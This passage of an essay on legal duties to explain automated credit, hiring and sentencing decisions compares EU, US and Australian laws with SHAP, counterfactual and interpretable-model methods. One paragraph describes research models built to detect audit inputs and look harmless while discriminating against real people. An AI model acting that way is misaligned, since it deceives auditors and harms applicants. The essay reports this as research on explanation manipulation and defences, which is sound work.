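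A person who relies on Article 86 now faces two difficulties. The first is that it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the deferred sections. A deployer can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The person can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. She can add that the legislators justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, neither of which an employer needs in order to explain a rejection.

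The second, more serious difficulty is that, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, so on a literal reading the deployer of every Annex III system now in use is exempt, and Article 86 has almost nothing to apply to before December 2027.

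The exemption could also last much longer, because Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends it to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could use a hiring product first sold in 2026 for years without having to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The recital is about product requirements and certification, so a court might decide that the legislators did not mean to suspend an individual right. But the wording of the article favours the deployer. Much may then depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

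### Why Article 86 gives way, and what the credit directive adds

Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Without this limit, a bank that refused a loan automatically would owe the applicant two explanations of the same decision under two different standards. Instead, the GDPR governs solely automated decisions, and Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part. The applicant loses nothing where the GDPR applies, because an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data should tell her more than an account of the system's role.

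For consumer loans, a third law now fills most of that gap. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). It covers every creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a bank employee makes the decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also ask for human intervention, give her own view, and have the assessment and the decision reviewed.

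The directive puts the duty to explain on the lender. A bank that relies on a credit agency's score, as in the SCHUFA case, must now give the consumer an explanation that includes the logic of the automated processing, so it has a strong reason to require the agency by contract to supply the necessary information. The consumer can also use the explanation immediately when asking for a review, a right that Article 86 does not provide. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so it would not help a rejected job applicant, or CK with her phone contract.

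### California, Colorado and Australia

California and Colorado both have rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules differ in how much human involvement exempts a decision and in how much the person affected can find out.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, adopted in 2025, cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The GDPR has a similar limit, covering only "solely" automated decisions, but the California regulations specify what the reviewer has to do.

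Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it and describe in general terms how it works. If a person asks, they must explain its logic well enough for her to understand how it processed her data to produce an output about her. They must also explain how they used that output. They can withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy statute exempts much of the data that lenders and credit agencies handle under federal law, so the regulations matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

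Colorado's law covers more decisions but requires less explanation. For the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* to apply, the system's output need only have been more than a trivial factor and have affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring the person. The organisation must give notice before it uses the system, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. On request, it must also name the system and its developer and list the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

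The letter does not have to say why the person was refused. Colorado's earlier AI Act, which the state repealed before it took effect, would have required the principal reasons. A rejected applicant in the position the Eightfold plaintiffs describe would learn from the letter that software had ranked her and, if she asked, what kinds of data it had used, but not which kinds had lowered her score.

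In Colorado, the person who reviews a decision gets more information than the applicant. A meaningful human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the decision, have the authority to overturn it, and not simply default to the output. The applicant can ask for such a review, but the organisation has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can have factual errors in her data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. If the organisation withholds a trade secret, it must tell her so, but it does not have to submit the disputed information to an independent authority to weigh the interests, which the CJEU requires in Europe.

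A lender that already sends the federal notices does not need to send another if they also contain what Colorado requires. The same letter can include a brief statement that an automated system influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the details depend on rules that he must adopt by 1 January. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI may delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

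Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is lighter still. If an organisation uses computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people, its privacy policy must state the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the programs use to make them. The duty does not require the organisation to explain an individual refusal.

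### From the main features to the whole model

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, sorted European duties to explain private-sector decisions into four levels. The lowest level requires the decision-maker to name the main features behind a decision, and the second requires naming all of them. The third requires explaining how the features combined to produce the decision, and the fourth requires disclosing the whole model.

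Bibal and colleagues' example of the lowest level is the duty of online marketplaces to tell consumers the "main parameters" that determine a ranking. Their example of the second level is a Belgian law that requires insurers to disclose all the criteria they use to divide customers into groups. They put the official guidelines on the GDPR at both the second and third levels, because the guidelines mention the criteria for a decision and the rationale behind it. Their example of the highest level is a rule that lets financial regulators demand information about a firm's trading algorithms.

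Most of the laws discussed here are newer than the scale. The table applies its levels to them, with the GDPR for comparison.

| Law | Who tells whom | When | What | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Within 30 days, or on request | Specific principal reasons | Main features |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lender to applicant | With the refusal | Credit score and its key factors | Main features of the score |
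| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to person affected | On request | Procedure and principles actually applied | Combination of features |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and its staff | With the system | What they need to interpret and oversee it | Not fixed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to person affected | On request | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | Main features at most |
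| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | On request | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Probably combination of features |
| California | Business to consumer | Before use, more on request | How the system processed the person's data | Probably combination of features |
| Colorado | Deployer to consumer | Before use and within 30 days of refusal | Role of the system, categories of data on request | Below the scale |
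| Australia | Organisation to the public | In the privacy policy | Kinds of data and decisions | Below the scale |

Bibal and colleagues argue that only the top level requires an interpretable model. For a black box, engineers can estimate the main features by altering the inputs and measuring how much the predictions change. They can also list all the features, but the list may be too long to be useful unless they force the model to use fewer. To show how features combined in one case, they can use a post-hoc method such as LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around a single decision.

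Even at the top level, the argument depends on what disclosure means. Bibal and colleagues consider it insufficient for a trading firm to give a regulator every number in a neural network, because nobody could understand the result. But the rule they cite requires information about the firm's trading systems without stating that the regulator must be able to follow each computation. None of the laws in the table expressly requires an interpretable model either.

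The scale also measures how much an organisation must disclose, not how accurate the disclosure must be. ECOA is at the lowest level, but it requires the few reasons a lender gives to be the real ones. A lender with a black box may find this harder to comply with than a law that accepts a rough account of the whole system. The strongest official pressure towards readable models has come from such demands for accuracy, in the CFPB's withdrawn circular and the Dutch authority's draft guidance on the GDPR.

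For decisions by public authorities, a readable model may still not be enough. Bibal and colleagues point out that an administration must state all the factual and legal grounds for its decision, and that a judge must also answer the parties' arguments. A small decision tree could show that an agency refused a benefit because of the applicant's income and household size, but not which legal provision makes household size relevant. An official would have to explain that part.

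## The case for explaining black-box models after the fact

None of the laws described so far expressly requires a model that people can read, so a lender may keep a black box and use a separate method to explain each decision. The first argument for allowing this is accuracy. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the most accurate model on large modern datasets is often one that even experts struggle to interpret. Where that is true, giving up the complex model means more mistakes, including more refusals of people who would have repaid, most of whom would prefer a loan to a refusal they can understand.

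Explaining a model after the fact also protects trade secrets, because many methods require running the model but not publishing it. It gives the applicant a sentence or a short list that she can use. Wachter and colleagues point out that human working memory holds around seven items, while the neural networks of 2017 had more than ten million parameters. They doubt that anyone can give a comprehensible account of such a model's internal logic, and warn that legally requiring one could prohibit many standard methods.

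Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, rejects post-hoc methods but concedes that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model to read the documents and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. The proposal is still only a design, and its main unsolved problem is translating free text into the network's variables.

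### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in a paper written in 2017 and published in 2018. In their view, such an explanation should ideally describe the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different outcome. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000.

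To find the closest input, engineers reverse the training process. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model, whereas this search holds the model fixed and adjusts one person's data:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the model's output for the altered data and y′ the output she wants. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, while the distance d keeps x′ near x. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's spread and adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then adds little to the distance if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing all of them slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

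The choice of distance greatly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. With a cruder distance, the search produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the recommended distance, it left earlier grades unchanged. A white student with a test score of 18.3 would have needed a score of 34.9 to get an average prediction. To get the same prediction, a Black student with a score of 28.0 would have needed to score 33.5 and to be white.

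That last result is evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the decision.

### SHAP and the division of a score

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its features. SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's joint earnings among its members. To score income, for example, it measures how much the model's average output changes once the applicant's income is known. The answer depends on which of her other features are already known, so SHAP averages over every order in which they could become known:

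$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all M features, and S is any subset of F without feature i. In the most widely used version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

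Consider a loan model with two features, which predicts these risks of default:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate income | 2% | 10% |
| Low income | 6% | 30% |

Suppose a quarter of all applicants fall into each cell, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. It refuses an applicant with a low income and late payments, whose risk is 30%. The average risk is 12% among all applicants, 18% among those with low incomes, and 20% among those with late payments. Her low income adds 6 percentage points if it comes first (from 12 to 18) and 10 if it comes second (from 20 to 30), so its SHAP score is the average, 8. Late payments add 8 or 12, so their score is 10. The average risk of 12% and the two scores add up to her 30%.

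Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up feature scores in this way, only the Shapley rule meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes to give that feature more effect. LIME, which approximates the model near one case, breaks at least one of these conditions with its usual settings. SHAP's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The number of groups S doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 21 features, so software usually estimates the scores.

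The conditions don't determine the comparison group. If the lender compares the same applicant only with other people who have late payments, the average risk is 20%, low income scores 10 and late payments score 0. The model and the decision are the same and the arithmetic is correct, but late payments no longer count as one of the two reasons for the refusal. Regulation B's commentary would probably not allow such a narrow group, since it refers lenders to applicants near the pass mark or to all applicants. The European laws don't specify a comparison group.

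### Disagreement and manipulation

Such choices can be abused. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that recognised the artificial cases and behaved innocuously on them, while discriminating against real people. The explanations then attributed the models' decisions to harmless features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

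Honest users can also get conflicting explanations from different methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more often. This makes the explanations more consistent, but methods that agree can still both be misleading.

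*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters more for a refused loan than for a company debugging its own software. An engineer wants the most revealing explanation, while a bank that expects a legal challenge wants one that gives the applicant no grounds to contest the decision. The bank can usually find such an explanation without cheating, by choosing among several defensible methods and settings. The paper concludes that a society unwilling to give banks this discretion has to forbid them from using black-box models.

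That conclusion seems too strong for the examples above. A regulator could prescribe the method, the comparison group and the distance measure, and require lenders to keep a copy of each model so that an inspector can repeat the calculation. This would remove much of their freedom to choose a convenient explanation, but it would not make the prescribed explanation a good one.

### When an explanation is informative

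*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trouble does not come from bad methods or bad faith. The paper, which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, examines how much an honest, exactly computed explanation lets someone conclude about how the model treats other cases. People use explanations to draw such conclusions. An applicant who plans to reapply with a higher income, for example, is relying on a prediction about a case the model has not yet decided.

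The framework begins with all the models that the applicant considers possible, such as all decision trees. Her own result rules out every model that would have given her a different one, and the explanation rules out every model for which it would be wrong. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a random sample of other applicants on which the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than they could before the explanation. It is uninformative if, however large the sample, the explanation almost certainly rules out no patterns.

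This is a low standard, and it differs from faithfulness, since an explanation that only repeats the applicant's score is perfectly faithful but uninformative. The table gives the main results of Günther and colleagues. A gradient measures how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €25,000", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision.

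| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even if their steepness is limited | Smooth functions whose steepness is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth |
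| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions of known maximum steepness, if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex models. One applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output overall and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can treat those cases separately and still give any outputs to any finite list of other people. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

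The two-feature loan model shows the opposite case. If the refused applicant knows that the model has only four cells of equal size, and receives her risk of 30% and the SHAP scores of 8 and 10, she can calculate that someone with only a low income has a predicted risk of at most 7%, and someone with only late payments at most 11%. Both are below the 20% threshold, so solving either problem would get her the loan. If the model instead had 20 features, each divided into ten bands, she would receive 20 scores, but there would be 10²⁰ possible kinds of applicant.

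The theorems may not apply fully to every credit model in use. They assume features whose exact values two people almost never share, whereas many credit features are counts or categories. They also concern only what an applicant can rule out with certainty. A trained model is rarely as erratic as the worst one in its class, and an experienced analyst might reasonably guess its output for similar applicants. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments like these to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can give useful hints to someone exploring data or debugging code. But an applicant in a dispute with her bank has no access to the model and little reason to assume that it is well behaved.

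### Two loan models with the same explanation

Suppose two lenders each refuse an applicant who earns €30,000, and both tell her that she would have got the loan if she earned €34,000. The first lender's model approves everyone who earns €34,000 or more. The second lender's model approves only people who earn between €34,000 and €34,500, perhaps because a few borrowers in that band happened to repay. She finds a job that pays €36,000 and applies again. The first lender approves her and the second refuses, although both explanations were true.

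It would not help her if both lenders guaranteed that €34,000 was the nearest income with a different result. She could then conclude that they would refuse her at any income less than €4,000 away from her own, which is why a guaranteed nearest counterfactual counts as informative. But she wants to know what happens above €34,000, where the two models differ.

The example is artificial, but the pattern also occurs in ordinary models. Günther and colleagues show it in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, where the decision flips back just beyond the counterfactual. Practical software searches for counterfactuals by rules of thumb, so it isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

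### Scores against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reaches a more favourable result because it addresses a different question. The researchers scored ten common post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method identifies only features that matter, gives similar explanations for similar cases and resists manipulation. They used ChatGPT to propose initial scores, then revised all of them after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision of the Act requires.

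For Article 86, which gives affected people the right to an explanation, SHAP scores 1.0 out of 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. Its overall score is the average, 0.80. Anchors score 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scores 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME. SHAP also scores highest for the duties towards deployers in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires (0.76).

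These numbers compare the methods with one another and, as Sovrano and colleagues say, do not prove that any of them complies with the Act. The scale starts at 0.2 because the lowest mark counts as one fifth. The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the marks, which are more debatable. SHAP's four out of five for resisting manipulation is hard to reconcile with the attack by Slack and colleagues. The study also leaves out interpretable models, so it does not show whether applying SHAP to a black box serves Article 86 better than using a small decision tree.

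The study's high mark for SHAP's faithfulness is compatible with the theorems, because exact SHAP scores can correctly divide one output among the features without determining the model's other outputs. The marks for counterfactuals point to a more practical problem. DiCE gets the lowest mark for stability because its search starts from random points, so an applicant who asked for an explanation twice might get two different answers.

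### What lenders could add

Günther and colleagues suggest the best reply to their own results, which is to tell the applicant how stable the model is along with the explanation. Suppose a model approves any score above 0, and the lender tells a refused applicant that an income of €36,000 would have given her a score of 0.2. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 for each €1,000 of income, she knows that any income between €34,000 and €38,000 would have been enough. The lender with the narrow band could not truthfully give this guarantee.

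A lender can easily get such information for a single feature. Running the model in €100 steps from €20,000 to €60,000, with the applicant's other data unchanged, takes 401 runs and would reveal the narrow band. Getting this information is much harder for features that change together. Wachter and colleagues note that a higher income may come from a change of career, which can alter other features too.

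Defenders of post-hoc methods can also cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice suggested telling people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. A lender could read this as approval of a single counterfactual, but the wording fits an explanation of how the result varies across a range of incomes at least as well, and only that explanation would show how the two lenders differ.

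Wachter and colleagues proposed a different kind of guarantee, in which the lender commits by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. The applicant's approval would then no longer depend on how the model behaves or whether the lender replaces it before she reapplies. Because the lender would bear the risk of an erratic model, it would have a reason to avoid one. But the promise would not help someone who thinks the original refusal was wrong.

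Huang and Grote would let applicants submit a limited number of altered applications to the model themselves, with help from a case worker. One query at €36,000 would have been enough to tell the two lenders apart. Lenders would also find it harder to pick the explanation that suits them. The number of queries has to be limited because someone with enough of them can reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it, but the fewer queries an applicant has, the less likely she is to find what she needs.

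Stability guarantees also have a drawback, because a lender can give one only if its model is stable. With this requirement, post-hoc methods no longer work with every model, and the lender may lose some accuracy by restricting its model. The model would not have to be simple enough for people to read, though. A decision tree with a maximum depth of 20 satisfies the theorem on SHAP, yet it can have more than a million leaves.

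## The case for using only models simple enough to read

A lender that can guarantee how its black box behaves still needs a second method to explain each refusal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should replace both with interpretable models when decisions have serious consequences. An interpretable model's own calculation is the explanation.

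### Why a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. If a readable imitation matched the black box in every case, the lender could use the imitation and discard the black box. If it matched only 90% of the time, the explanation would be wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant could tell whether hers was wrong. Even full agreement on outputs would not show that the two models use the same features, a problem that also applies to ProPublica's approximation to COMPAS.

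This argument works against imitations, but a counterfactual can be exactly true because it describes only one other case. Rudin objects that narrow explanations leave out too much to show what the model is doing, and the theorems of Günther and colleagues support this objection for very flexible models. So the lender's explanations will be either wrong for some people or true but narrow.

Rudin proposes two rules. The first would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so it would at least have to try them.

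The ban is less absolute than the paper's title suggests, since it permits a black box that is more accurate. Rudin had worked on many high-stakes applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found one that needed a black box. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could keep companies out of fields where machine learning would help, and that companies charging for each prediction could lose their profits. As a remedy, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

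### A scorecard, from features to reasons

A scorecard gives points for each feature and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a lender uses the following four lines and approves anyone with at least 60 points. The last column gives the average points of people who scored at or just above 60.

| Feature | Points | Applicant | Her points | Average near the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
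| Late payments in two years | None 30, one 15, more 0 | One | 15 | 22 |
| Share of available credit in use | Under 30% 25, 30–70% 15, more 0 | 80% | 0 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | Over five years 20, two to five 10, less 0 | Six years | 20 | 13 |
| Credit enquiries in six months | Up to one 15, two or three 10, more 0 | Two | 10 | 11 |
| Total | | | 45 | 62 |

The applicant has 45 points, so the lender refuses her. The lender reports her largest shortfalls against the last column, following the method in Regulation B's commentary. These are 16 points for credit use and 7 for late payments, so the letter gives "the proportion of available credit in use" and "late payments on credit accounts" as the principal reasons.

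If the applicant also has the scorecard, she can see that she could have reached 60 points by cutting her credit use to 70%, or by waiting, with nothing else changing, until the late payment was more than two years old. If the 80% is a clerical error and the true figure is 60%, she can show that the lender should have approved her. These calculations are exact. The lender still has some choice over the reasons, because comparing her with all applicants instead could change their order. She also cannot learn from the scorecard why using 80% of one's credit should earn no points.

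People wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions criminologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 model for predicting parole violations, which gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can be openly prejudiced, but anyone who reads it can see the prejudice. Modern software chooses the features and points from data. One such program, RiskSLIM, produced a five-line scorecard for predicting rearrest within three years. A score of 1 means a 50% risk, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. Each additional point multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 2.7.

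### Three rules against COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives a list that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
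3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list f that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for length:

$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

Here n is the number of past cases, and size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them and found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

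On the county's data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. But the many extra factors in COMPAS create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. According to Rudin, COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know this. The three rules leave it out too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

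The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, a judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine a sentence, and it required reports to carry written warnings, including one that the formula is a trade secret. Those warnings caution judges, but a defendant still can't learn from them how much any answer counted, whereas Loomis could have used the three rules to work out his own prediction.

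Loomis could also have challenged the rules themselves. They predict arrest for a 23-year-old man with three prior offences, but not once he turns 24. The first rule applies only to men, and Loomis had already objected, unsuccessfully, to COMPAS's use of sex.

COMPAS is weaker evidence against complicated models than against secret ones. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read it if the company published it. Better evidence on complexity comes from the studies Rudin cites, in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods across many definitions and types of crime.

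### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines and asked researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won a Recognition Award from FICO. The original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), points out that each of the 23 features was meaningful on its own, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

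The entry is a kind of additive model, which gives points for each feature separately and adds them up, like a scorecard with finer steps. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how it works. The team sorted the features into ten groups, such as past delinquency and length of credit history. Each group k produces its own estimate of the risk of default, and a second layer combines the ten estimates:

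$$r_k(x)=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in G_k}f_p(x_p)\Bigr),\qquad r(x)=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\,r_k(x)\Bigr)$$

G_k is the set of features in group k, f_p gives the points for feature p, and α_k is the weight of the group. The constants b_k and b set the starting level, and σ turns a total into a probability. One feature is an outside agency's risk estimate, where higher is better. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094, with three steps in between. The team made the software keep such steps in order, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

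The model classified 73.8% of borrowers correctly, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost and 73.1% for the best neural network. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees, which are black boxes that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These differences in accuracy are much smaller than the variation of about two percentage points between rounds of testing. All three models used the team's stepped features. With the original features, XGBoost classified only 70.9% correctly, so preparing the data made more difference than the choice between these models.

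The reasons come from the model's actual calculation, but someone still has to select them. For a sample applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, Chen and colleagues select the two groups of factors that add most to the risk, then the two largest factors in each. In one group, these are delinquency in the past year and too few accounts without any delinquency. In the other, they are an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth, so the fourth reason adds no information. Because only two groups are selected, a serious problem in a third would be left out.

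### Why many models fit equally well

Rudin's explanation for such ties is that a limited number of past cases cannot single out one best model, which can be true even if the world is not simple. If a lender tests a model on 1,000 borrowers and it predicts 74% of outcomes correctly, chance alone can move that figure by a percentage point or two, and many different models may score within that range. When features overlap, as late payments and heavy credit use often do, a model can rely on either and make nearly the same predictions.

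The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform within a chosen margin of the best one. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and Rudin and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to read, though finding it can take a lot of computation.

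Rudin sees the variety of equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one they find most sensible without losing accuracy. The variety can be a problem for a refused applicant, because two equally accurate scorecards will give the same result for most people but not everyone. She can learn from the lender's scorecard why she was refused, but not whether another equally accurate one would have approved her.

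### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin and colleagues maintain that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They accept, however, that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy, and the penalty in the CORELS formula determines how much accuracy to give up for a smaller model. Their claim is therefore more plausible for additive models with dozens of curves than for lists of three rules.

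Advocates also argue that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of readable models, which is that people can find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on fixed data, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. This is only one project, but it matches the FICO result, where better features helped more than a different algorithm.

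*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test by people with no stake in the Duke model. It compared 16 kinds of model, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), on 51 datasets. The EBM is an additive model that also includes terms for pairs of features. Averaged over all the datasets, it was clearly behind. Its rating implies that LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees, would beat it about 80% of the time.

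On credit data, however, the wins were tiny. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Credit data | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO challenge | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
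| Credit card clients | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |

The EBM is within 0.01 of the best result on all four datasets, and it matches LightGBM on the FICO data. Logistic regression, which is easier to read, scores up to 0.043 lower. These results slightly overstate how well a readable EBM performs, because Erickson and colleagues combined several tuned versions of each model. A single tuned EBM scores 0.782 on the German data.

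Outside credit, simple models can be much less accurate. On a dataset about the structure of proteins, the EBM's typical error was 45% larger than the best model's. It also did worse at predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.852. Both datasets are tables of features, so meaningful columns don't guarantee that a simple model will match the best one. Additive models do badly when the outcome depends on three or more features acting together.

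The black boxes have improved since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a neural network with 220 million parameters, trained in advance on synthetic tables. The network takes in a lender's past cases together with the new applicant and outputs a prediction, without fitting a new formula to the lender's records. On the TabArena datasets, its rating implies that it would beat tuned LightGBM about 93% of the time. The published rankings leave out the EBM, so they don't show how much a lender would now gain by giving up a readable model. On the FICO data, an earlier network of this family led the EBM by only 0.002 in 2025.

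None of these comparisons studied real underwriting. TabArena excludes data that need a split by time, although a lender always uses data on earlier borrowers to predict whether later ones will repay. Prior Labs reports that, on time-split data in a wider benchmark, other black boxes still do better than its model. Credit data also record repayment only for people who got a loan, so they cannot show which model would have made better decisions about applicants whom lenders refused. For credit, the evidence does not establish that black boxes never bring a gain, but it supports Rudin's duty to report, because a lender that claims to need a black box should have to show that gain.

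### Who has to prove what

Rudin would put the burden on the organisation, which could use a black box only where no equally accurate readable model exists. Nobody can prove that such a model doesn't exist. The organisation can show only that it searched, and it has little reason to search hard if it wants to keep its black box. The duty to report has the same weakness. Rudin describes this problem in research too, where authors put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals.

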